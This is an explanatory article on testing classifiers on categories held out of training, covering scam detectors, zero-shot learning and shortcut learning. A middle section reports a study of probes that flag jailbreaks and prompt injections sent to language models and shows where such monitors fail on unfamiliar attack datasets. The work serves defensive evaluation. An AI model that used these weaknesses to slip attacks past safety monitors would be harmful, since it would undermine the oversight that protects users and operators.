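# Testing machine-learning models on categories they have not seen

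## What seen and unseen categories are

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "dog" or "cat" for a photograph. Developers usually test a classifier on new examples of the kinds they trained it on. In a held-out-category test, which is stricter, the tester removes one or more whole kinds of example from the training data, trains the classifier on the rest, and measures it on the kinds left out. Researchers run such tests to find out whether a classifier has learned a general concept, such as "dog" or "scam", or only the particular dogs and scams in its training data.

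Suppose a bank wants to flag scam text messages sent to its customers. Its engineers collect four kinds of scam: fake parcel notices, fake prize draws, fake security alerts, and pleas from a supposed relative with a new phone number. For each kind, they also collect honest messages on the same topic, so that the detector cannot succeed by flagging everything that mentions a parcel. The detector is right on 97% of new messages of these four kinds. Then criminals start sending fake job offers. On an even mix of these and real messages from recruiters, the detector is right 71% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The engineers could not have predicted this drop from the 97% figure, because they had tested the detector only on kinds of message it was trained on. They could have got an early estimate by training on the other three kinds and testing on the prize draws.

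### Basic terms

The correct answer for an input is its label, here "scam" or "honest". The classifier learns from the labelled messages in the training set. The engineers then measure its performance on the test set, which holds labelled messages they kept out of training. They can build the classifier from scratch, but more often they fine-tune an existing large language model, which means they continue its training on their own labelled messages. Training a probe takes less computation and leaves the large model unchanged. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the large model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes a message).

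Most engineers split their data into training and test sets at random, so the same categories appear in both. Cross-validation repeats the split so that each part of the data serves once as the test set, then averages the results. In leave-one-category-out cross-validation, each part is a whole category. With five kinds of scam, for example, engineers train five detectors, each on four kinds, and test each detector on the kind left out of its training.

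Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It can be misleading when one label is rare. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a city where it snows on 25 days in a century. A model that predicts "no snow" every day would be 99.93% accurate but have no predictive power. Scams are also rare among real messages, so researchers often report other measures alongside accuracy.

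These other numbers are based on the score that most detectors give each input. A person chooses a threshold, and the detector reports a scam when the score is above it. The false-positive rate is the share of honest messages that the detector flags at that threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. As Google's *Classification* course page explains, 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

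Suppose a detector gives three scams scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three honest messages scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a scam with an honest message, and the scam scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three scams and flags one of the three honest messages, a false-positive rate of 33%. With a threshold of 0.7, it still catches two scams but flags no honest messages, and the AUROC is still 0.89.

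### Notation

Every example has an input x, a label y and a category g. A category is a group of examples of the same recognisable type, such as prize-draw messages, both fake and honest. A source, by contrast, is the dataset or collection procedure that an example came from. For instance, a bank might gather some of its fake job offers from customer complaints and the rest from a police archive. These offers would all belong to one category but come from two sources.

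The classifier f turns x into a prediction f(x). It never receives g, which only the tester uses. Write A(g) for the accuracy on category g, that is, the share of test examples from g for which f(x) = y. Let S be the set of seen categories, those with labelled examples in the training data. Let U be the set of unseen categories in the test, those with no labelled examples in the training data and no part in tuning (the choice of settings such as the threshold). Then:

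- In-distribution accuracy, A(S), is the average of A(g) over the categories in S, measured on examples outside the training set.
- Held-out-category accuracy, A(U), is the average of A(g) over the categories in U.
- The category gap is A(S) − A(U).

For the bank's detector, A(S) is 97%, A(U) is 71% and the gap is 26 percentage points. The same definitions work with AUROC in place of accuracy. The gap means little without both scores, since a detector that scores 55% on both seen and unseen categories has a gap of zero but is nearly useless.

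### Three problems that share the word "unseen"

Researchers use "unseen" for at least three problems. In each, the fake job offer is new to the classifier, but the problems differ in the correct output and in the help the classifier gets.

| Problem | What training supplies | Correct output for a fake job offer |
|---|---|---|
| New subtype of a known label | Four kinds of scam, all labelled "scam", and honest messages | "Scam" |
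| Zero-shot learning | Four kinds of scam, each labelled with its own name, and a description of job scams | "Job scam" |
| Open-set recognition | Four kinds of scam, each labelled with its own name | "None of the known kinds" |

Held-out-category tests of detectors use new subtypes of a known label. A lie detector given a new kind of lie should still output "lie". *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) examined the same problem in image recognition, such as whether a model can recognise Dalmatians as dogs when its training data for "dog" contains only Poodles and Terriers. The study grouped the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broader superclasses such as "ape", "bear" or "fruit". It then randomly divided the original classes within each superclass into non-overlapping training and test sets. The model had to name the superclass in both cases,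 so only the subtypes changed. Because all the photographs came from one dataset, differences in how they were collected could explain little of any drop in performance.

Standard image classifiers of the time lost more than 30% of their accuracy on the new subtypes in most cases. Retraining the last layer of a model on those subtypes recovered only part of the loss.

Santurkar and colleagues also ran the test on people, because if people could not extend a grouping to the new subtypes, the two halves would not really be the same task. Annotators saw photographs sorted into two unnamed groups and then placed photographs of new subtypes in one group or the other. Their accuracy fell only slightly, and for two of the four sets of superclasses the fall was within the margin of error. This establishes that the task is fair, but it is weaker as a comparison between people and machines. The annotators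 chose between two groups at a time, while the models chose among 13 or more. Also, a Dalmatian is not an unseen category for an adult who has seen one before, even with the group names hidden.

Whether a Dalmatian belongs to an unseen category depends on the labels a classifier uses. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) divides the changes between training and test data into semantic shift, in which new categories appear, and covariate shift, in which the categories stay the same but other features change, as when a camera system records familiar objects at night. For a classifier trained without Dalmatians, a Dalmatian in the test data is a semantic shift if the classifier names breeds, but a covariate shift if it labels every breed "dog", because only features such as the spots are then new. Anyone making a claim about unseen categories therefore needs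 to state which labels the classifier uses as well as which categories are unseen.

Ordinary classifiers divide the whole space of possible inputs among the classes they know, so they assign every input to one of those classes, however strange the input is. Open-set recognition addresses this defect. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formalized the problem in 2013 in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, adding a penalty for assigning known classes to regions far from any training data. The simplest form of their method adds a second boundary parallel to the usual one and accepts only inputs that fall between the two. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, distinguish open-set recognition from the older practice of declining to answer when confidence is low, which still assumes that every input belongs to some known class.

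Geng and colleagues also measure how open a problem is, using the formula 1 − √(2T/(T + E)), where T is the number of classes in training and E the number in testing. Openness is zero when the two sets are the same. With four kinds of scam in training and five in testing it is about 0.06, and with four and twelve it is about 0.29. An output of "none of the known kinds" might usefully prompt the bank to send a message to a human reviewer, but it doesn't establish whether the message is a scam.

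### The origin of zero-shot learning

Much of the method for testing on unseen categories comes from zero-shot learning, where a classifier has to name a class it has been given no examples of. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, took up the problem because the world contains tens of thousands of object classes and people had assembled labelled image collections for very few of them. They described the classes without labelled images by the attributes those classes share with known ones. They assembled over 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and matched them to an existing table, from psychology research, of how strongly people associate each animal with 85 attributes. They then trained on some of the animals and tested on others.

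Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, set out how the best-known version of the method works. A separate classifier for each attribute learns from the seen animals to estimate the probability that a photograph shows, say, stripes. For a new photograph x, each candidate class c then gets the score

score(c) = ∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

where aₘᶜ is the value of attribute m for class c in the table, the upper probability comes from the attribute classifier, and the lower one is how common that value is among the training classes. The class with the highest score wins. Suppose that the attributes are stripes and hooves, that 10% of the training animals have stripes and 40% have hooves, and that the classifiers give a photograph a 90% chance of stripes and an 80% chance of hooves. "Zebra" scores (0.9/0.1) × (0.8/0.4) = 18. "Tiger", which has stripes and no hooves, scores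 (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.6) = 3. The program answers "zebra" without having had a zebra in training.

The name "zero-shot learning" dates from the same year. In *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues defined it as learning a classifier that must predict labels absent from its training set. Their classifier also works in two steps. It predicts a list of properties from the input, then finds the class with the nearest list in a table. For example, if the five properties are whether an animal has fur, has a tail, breathes under water, eats meat and moves slowly, the code for a dog is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. A wolf has the same code, so the table needs enough properties to give every class its own code. Palatucci and colleagues proved that the number of wrongly predicted properties the method can tolerate depends on how far a class's code is from the nearest other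 codes in the table.

One study tested the method on brain scans of nine people who were thinking about 60 different objects. For each of the 1,770 possible pairs of words, the classifier trained on the other 58 words and then matched the two remaining scans to the pair. When the objects were described by people's answers to 218 questions about each one, the average accuracy was 80.9%, against 50% for guessing. The classifier had usually trained on words similar to the two it was tested on, because the 60 objects came in 12 groups of five. When "bear" and "dog" were left out, for example, it still trained on "cat", "cow" and "horse". Leaving out all five animals together would have been a harder test, and would have measured whether the classifier could recognise objects from a new group.

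Tests on new subtypes keep the central rule of this work, that training and test classes must not overlap. They also keep Xian and colleagues' requirement that the tester tune the settings on a third set of classes, separate from both. They do not need the table of attributes, because the label "scam" already exists and the detector does not have to name the kind of scam.

### What counts as having learned the concept

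For the purposes of a test, a classifier has learned a concept to the extent that it correctly classifies members of categories absent from its training data. This operational definition gives testers something they can measure. The measurement is evidence about the concept, but it does not define what a concept is.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to define the difference exactly. It treats a concept as a set of rules that describe objects, and an interpretation as a function that marks each possible example as valid or invalid. One interpretation is correct. Nobody can check a learner on every example, so examiners use a few well-chosen questions. This works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku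 wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the error. A few right answers show that a learner understands the whole concept only if the questions can catch every way the learner might misunderstand it.

Mancoridis and colleagues found that this assumption often failed for language models. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even for concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples (guessing would misclassify half) and failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example. Newer models may well do better, but the argument about what a test can rule out does not depend on these rates.

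The same argument applies to a held-out category. If the bank's detector has learned the rule "contains a link and a deadline", it will miss fake job offers that have neither, and the test will reveal the problem. If it has learned "asks for money or personal details", it may do well on fake job offers, which commonly ask for a registration fee or a copy of a passport. The engineers may then conclude that it has learned what a scam is, but it will still miss a swindler who spends the first month on friendly conversation without asking for anything.

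## Why accuracy on familiar categories is not enough

On a random split, a scam detector that has learned only patterns specific to its training categories can score as well as one that has learned what defines a scam, and it may even score higher.

### An example with two cues

In the example of the bank and its four kinds of scam, a detector might use either of two cues to separate scams from honest messages. The first, a request for money or personal details, is right 90% of the time in every category, because some scammers save the request for a later message and some honest senders do need details. The second is a set of four stock phrases, one for each kind of scam, which scammers copy from each other and honest senders never use. Every scam in the four training categories contains its phrase, so this cue is right 100% of the time there. Fake job offers contain none of the four phrases,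 so a detector that relies on the phrases labels every recruitment message "honest" and is right 50% of the time on an even mix of fake and real ones.

| Cue the detector relies on | Accuracy on a random split | Accuracy on a new category | Category gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for money or details | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Stock phrases | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

An engineer who chooses the detector by random-split accuracy will pick the one that is useless on job offers. A larger random test set would only confirm the 100% accuracy. Holding out the prize draws would expose the problem. After training on the other three kinds of scam, the phrase detector can match only three phrases, none of which appears in a prize-draw message, so its accuracy on those messages is 50%.

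Giving the detector both cues does not solve the problem either. A standard way to combine independent cues is to weight each one by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the cue is right in training. The request for money gets a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. The phrases get ln 999, or about 6.9, even if they are right only 99.9% of the time. For a fake job offer that asks for a passport, the total is 2.2 − 6.9 = −4.7, so the detector outputs "honest". Because the phrases have the larger weight, they determine the output whenever the two cues disagree, and accuracy on the new category is still 50%.

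The phrase detector is sometimes the better choice, however. If a share u of all messages comes from new categories, its overall accuracy is 100 − 50u percent, which is above 90% when u is below one fifth. It would suit a bank if the criminals targeting it never changed their methods.

Researchers use the term shortcut for a cue, like the stock phrases, that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a model might learn by which tests they pass. Some rules fit the training examples but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting and shows up on a random split. Shortcuts pass the random split and fail only when the test data come from somewhere else. In a common example, given in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*,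 a photo collection shows cows on pasture and camels on sand, and a model learns to label any animal on green grass a cow.

A shortcut can also reverse outside the training data, which hurts accuracy more than if it disappeared. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a task in which shape determines the label. When colour matched the label in 98% of training examples but only 2% of test examples, an ordinary learner reached about 99% accuracy in training and 14% on the test, where guessing would give 50%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

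A learner can rely on a shortcut even when the real cue is easy to learn. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that this happens even with simple linear classifiers, and gave two reasons. The geometric reason is that a classifier can often separate the training data with smaller coefficients if it uses the shortcut for most examples and other features for the few exceptions. The statistical reason is that when examples that follow the shortcut greatly outnumber those that break it, the usual training procedure takes a very long time to stop relying on the shortcut.

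### A test on malicious prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters for classifiers that flag malicious prompts sent to language models. Earlier papers had reported AUROCs above 0.99 for such classifiers. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts, 47% of the total, were harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information.

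The classifiers were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a language model's activations at the end of the user's message and convert it into a probability that the prompt is malicious. Fomin trained probes on four language models and scored them with two kinds of cross-validation. The first was ordinary cross-validation, with prompts from every dataset in both training and test. The second was leave-one-source-out cross-validation, which works like leave-one-category-out but holds out whole datasets.

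| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, whole datasets held out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two scores in the last row differ by 16.9 points, which rounding cannot explain, but the difference does not affect the points below.) For Llama, an AUROC of 0.912 means an 8.8% chance of ranking a benign prompt above a malicious one, 22 times the previous 0.4%. These figures pool the predictions for all the held-out datasets, which can hide large differences between them.

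Six of the datasets came with an official test set. For these, Fomin measured the probe's accuracy on the test set after training it on other prompts from the same dataset. Fomin compared this with the probe's accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
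| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

These gaps are in accuracy, so they can't be compared with the AUROC gaps above. They are also somewhat rough, because the two columns use different samples of prompts and the deepset test set has only 116 prompts. Still, nobody could have predicted from the first column that safeguard would lose about one point of accuracy and enron more than sixteen.

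The makeup of Fomin's benchmark doesn't seem to fully explain the gap. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained. Six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a model could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. But the gap also appeared in the six datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Across five of these, excluding one that is 95% malicious, it averaged 12.5 points of accuracy.

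The size of the drop also depended on the language model in ways that are hard to predict. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the prompts in one held-out dataset of injections, while probes on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applies Fomin's protocol to 29 datasets and several probe designs. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. Which dataset was held out affected accuracy far more than the probe's design did.

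When a dataset is held out, the other datasets used in training may still contain the same kind of attack. In an appendix, Fomin therefore removed whole categories from training: harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections or benign prompts. Overall, AUROC fell by a further 2.8 points and accuracy by 2.6, but the losses varied widely between categories. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The benchmark has two datasets of harmful requests, whose activations are unusually similar, so when Fomin held out only one, the probe could still learn from the other. Accuracy on jailbreaks and indirect injections fell by one point or less, so training on other datasets of the same kind seems to have helped very little for those two categories. Accuracy on one injection dataset rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were removed from training.

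### What the probes had learned

Fomin looked for shortcuts using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, with about 47 active at a time. A second classifier used these features to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. With the raw activations, its accuracy was 89.1%. The information needed for a shortcut was therefore available, but this does not establish that the malicious-prompt probes used it.

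Fomin's measure of use is coefficient retention. A linear probe gives each feature j a coefficient wⱼ, its weight in the sum. Let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be the coefficient the same feature gets when dataset i is missing from training. Then

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 when all the datasets are present. When one dataset at a time is removed, the coefficient stays between 1.8 and 2.1, except in one case, where it drops to 0.1. Retention is based on the worst case, so here it is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05. The probe relied on the feature almost entirely because of that one dataset. A retention near 1 means the feature kept its weight whichever dataset was missing.

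Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 44% were on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. It also depends on how many datasets the benchmark has, because retention is based on the minimum across datasets, which each additional dataset can lower. The percentages are evidence that many influential features depend on particular datasets, but their exact values deserve little weight.

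Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts would have passed a simpler check because they were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. They looked like real signs of an attack, but they lost most of their weight when one dataset was left out.

Removing all the identified shortcuts barely changed the average AUROC across the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information and taking their place, and therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. Retention can help an engineer decide which features to trust when explaining a single prediction, but it has not explained the drop in performance.

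In another experiment, Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identify the dataset and deleted them before training the probe. Held-out performance fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made practically no difference. One injection dataset gained 21.4 points and another lost 34.4. If the dataset-identifying directions carried only information about the dataset, held-out performance should have stayed the same or improved. Information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about whether it is malicious, so removing one damages the other.

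That deletion was one of seven remedies that Fomin tried.

| Remedy | Change in overall held-out performance |
|---|---|
| Train against an adversary that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Delete the directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 points |
| Give small datasets more weight, by the inverse square root of size | −0.5 points |
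| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 points |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 points |
| Set the identified shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 points |

None of the remedies came near closing the gap. Fomin tuned them reasonably but not exhaustively, so a better version of one might do more. But the result fits an earlier one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared specialised methods for coping with new kinds of data on seven image datasets and found that careful ordinary training matched or beat them.

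Fomin also notes that the result depends on which datasets are in the benchmark. If they were collected in the same way, holding one out will understate the drop in real use. If they look unlike real traffic, the estimate could err in either direction. Another limit is that the test doesn't measure performance against attackers who adapt to the detector. In the comparison across language models, the reported gaps are, if anything, too small, because Fomin chose the layer to probe by its held-out performance, which tends to inflate the held-out score.

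### Whether one accuracy predicts the other

The case for trusting a random split is stronger than these results suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each on new data from the training distribution and on unfamiliar data, such as re-collected photographs, satellite images from later years or wildlife-camera pictures from new places. Models that did better on data from the training distribution nearly always did better on the unfamiliar data too. If raising performance on familiar data also raises it on unfamiliar data, a separate test might seem unnecessary for choosing between models.

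The relationship was close to a straight line once Miller and colleagues rescaled both accuracies:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. For models trained on ImageNet and tested on a re-collected version of it, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models. The figure was 98.4% for the satellite images. For the wildlife cameras, it was 88.1% among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 53.6% among models trained from scratch.

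Even when a line of this kind fits perfectly and models keep their ranking, their accuracy can still fall on new data. If the slope a is 0.7 and the intercept b is zero, a model with 99% accuracy on familiar data gets about 95% on the new data, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%. The first model is still the better one, but its error rate has risen from 1% to about 5%. An engineer who knew the line could calculate the new accuracy, but finding the line requires testing several models on the new data first.

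Other work on benchmarks supports the distinction between ranking models and predicting their error rates. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports results on new test sets for models that had been compared on the original for years. On one of them, the 13 best models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) likewise finds that changing the mix of test data affects rankings less than absolute scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet results can support claims about which model is better at classifying images, but are a poor basis for predicting the error rate on another set of images. The bank needs to know the error rate, because knowing which of five detectors is best does not tell its staff how many job scams will get through.

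Rankings can fail too, and Miller and colleagues' theory of the line helps explain when. They modelled the examples of each label as a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. Moving to new data brings the two clouds closer together or further apart, changes their spread, and shifts them in a random direction. They proved that all linear classifiers then fall near one line, and that their distance from it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned, so that in a space with thousands of dimensions the shift barely affects any given classifier. A shortcut violates this assumption because training makes the classifiers rely on a cue that no longer predicts the label in the new data.

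In the bank example, suppose several detectors each follow the stock phrases on a randomly chosen share s of messages and the request for money on the rest, with s varying between detectors. Each detector's accuracy is 90 + 10s percent on the familiar categories and 90 − 40s percent on the new category, job offers. For each point a detector gains on the familiar categories, it loses four on job offers, so the two accuracies rank the detectors in opposite orders.

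Miller and colleagues had already found cases where the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data does not hold. One is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to spot tumours. The test images come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

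Using the same tissue images, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that versions of a network that were more accurate on the familiar hospitals were often less accurate on the new one. To make these versions, they took ten networks that other researchers had trained and retrained the last layer of each many times, with different random starting points and for different lengths of time. They also trained sets of last layers with a penalty that forced the layers in each set to rely on different features from one another. Four of five further datasets showed the same pattern to some extent.

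Out-of-distribution accuracy can fall as in-distribution accuracy rises, and Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed this reversal because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the fully trained models and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal disappeared from their own data. Many researchers also keep only the version of each model with the best in-distribution accuracy, which hides the reversal even more thoroughly because it discards the versions that would have done better on other data. Teney and colleagues do not claim to know how common reversals are, but their evidence shows that a tester cannot assume in advance that the two accuracies rise together.

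On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data, which is puzzling if shortcuts are common. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out the conditions under which a change of data reveals that a model relies on shortcuts. Under those conditions, the strong positive relationship between the two accuracies disappears. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined still show it, which suggests that shortcuts still work in their test data. For example, a model that identifies cows by grass will pass a test on cows from another country if they stand on grass there too.

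The other explanation is that averaging over unfamiliar test data hides subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched for such subsets. For chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on these X-rays was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset with more than 70% of the images. In PACS, a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest such subset held only about 6% of the images.

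A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance. The correlation was therefore measured on models that had played no part in the search. Random subsets of images kept the positive correlation, and the most difficult images showed almost none. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the X-ray result. It is less clear what the images in the subset have in common. Certain conditions of the lining of the lung were only modestly more frequent in the subset, at 68% against 61% overall.

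Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrongly labelled training examples, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to create a negative correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on unfamiliar data. They also showed that collecting more data of the same sort may make the problem worse.

Recent work on data from several sources is closest to Fomin's setting. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines what happens when the link between source and label changes between training and use, for example when most positive examples come from one hospital in training and from another in use. Accuracy on the worst-served group in the training distribution was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy after the change, but the size of the change was a good one. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods that try to predict a model's performance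 on new data without labels. The methods failed where a strong shortcut defined the groups in the data, but worked moderately well on PACS when the groups were its object categories, all of which the models had seen in training.

In-distribution accuracy is a fair guide to how models will rank on new data when the categories stay the same and the change in the data is unrelated to the cues that training rewards. Most of the evidence for a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy comes from tests of this sort, on new photographs of familiar kinds of object. A new category of scam or attack is different because any cue that works by identifying the old categories stops working at once.

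A model's accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset also does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. One model scored 96.1% on data like its training data, 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also used accuracy on familiar data to predict accuracy on each unfamiliar dataset, and checked whether a model that beat the prediction on one dataset also beat it on the others. Sometimes it did, and sometimes better results than predicted on one dataset went with worse results than predicted on another. The same pair of datasets could show either pattern, depending on the model. The experiment covers one task and two families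 of older models, trained on at most 128 examples each.

For Fomin's four language models, holding out whole datasets changed the ranking as well as lowering the scores. In cross-validation, all four had AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999, with Gemma first and Llama last. With whole datasets held out, AUROCs ranged from 0.829 to 0.920. Gemma was still first, but Llama was second, about 0.07 above the larger Qwen model and 0.08 above the smaller. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but an engineer who used cross-validation to choose between Llama and either Qwen model would have picked the one that did worse on the held-out datasets.

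## Deciding what counts as an unseen category

The category gap depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between categories. Photographs of mugs look much like photographs of cups. If a dataset lists the two as separate categories, a tester can train a classifier on cups, hold out the mugs, and truthfully report a high score on an unseen category. The same classifier would probably score lower if the tester held out every kind of container instead.

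The simplest way to draw the boundaries between categories is to use the labels that came with the data. If the labels form a taxonomy, its upper level provides broader groups, such as "container" for cups, mugs and bins. Without a taxonomy, a person or a language model can read the list of categories and decide which ones belong together. The tester can also use embeddings, the lists of numbers a trained model uses to represent its inputs. One method is to find categories with very similar embeddings and keep them on the same side of the split. Another is to run a clustering algorithm that divides all the categories into groups with similar embeddings.

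### One dataset split five ways

Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on a single dataset in *Not All Splits Are Equal*. The task was to decide whether an object has a given attribute, such as "has four legs". A model that has learned this attribute from dogs should also recognise it in chairs. The dataset has 1,854 object concepts, such as cat, strawberry and chair, and 277 yes-or-no attributes, of which Fircă and colleagues kept the 211 that they could spread suitably over training and test sets. For each attribute, they trained a linear probe on some of the objects and tested it on the rest. The probes used photograph embeddings from four vision models: Swin-V2 and DINOv3, which learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

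They split the objects in five ways:

- **Random.** Each object goes to the training or test set by chance.
- **Language model.** ChatGPT-4o picked out pairs of similar objects, such as cup and mug, and both members of each pair went into the training set.
- **Similarity.** The objects with the closest neighbours, measured by their embeddings, went into the training set.
- **Clustering.** An algorithm sorted the objects into 100 clusters by their Swin-V2 embeddings, and each cluster went whole into one set.
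- **Supercategory.** People had already sorted the objects into 53 broad groups, such as "container" and "mammal", and each group went whole into one set.

The main measure was F1 selectivity. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged objects that have the attribute, with recall R, the share of objects with the attribute that the probe flags, as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Selectivity is this score minus the F1 expected from random guessing. Suppose that 10 of 100 test objects have four legs, and that a probe flags 12 objects, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is about 55%. Flagging half the objects at random would give an F1 of about 17%, so the selectivity against that baseline is 38 points.

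The other measure, correlation with supercategory, tests whether the probes rely on broad groups. For each attribute, Fircă and colleagues found the supercategory that contains the most objects with that attribute, and calculated what share of them it contains. If 80 of 100 four-legged objects are mammals, the share is 0.8. They then correlated this share with F1 selectivity across attributes. A clearly positive correlation means that probes do best on attributes concentrated in one group, as one would expect if, for example, the probe for "has four legs" had learned to detect mammals instead.

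| | Random | Language model | Similarity | Clustering | Supercategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, F1 selectivity | 45.0 | 43.7 | 42.8 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| CLIP, F1 selectivity | 43.6 | 42.0 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| Swin-V2, F1 selectivity | 43.2 | 42.0 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 25.1 |
| DINOv3, F1 selectivity | 40.0 | 38.2 | 36.9 | 34.3 | 27.1 |
| Correlation with supercategory, average | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

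(The 0.06 seems to average the sizes of the four correlations and ignore their signs. One of them is −0.14, and the ordinary average is about −0.02. Either figure is close to zero.)

The language-model and similarity splits had little effect on the scores because they left most objects ungrouped. ChatGPT-4o's groups covered only 12% of the objects, and the similarity method left out about 60%, so related objects still ended up on both sides of the split. Holding out whole clusters or supercategories lowered the scores much more and changed the ranking of the models. SigLIP beat CLIP on the random split but lost to it when supercategories were held out, while Swin-V2 dropped from third place to last.

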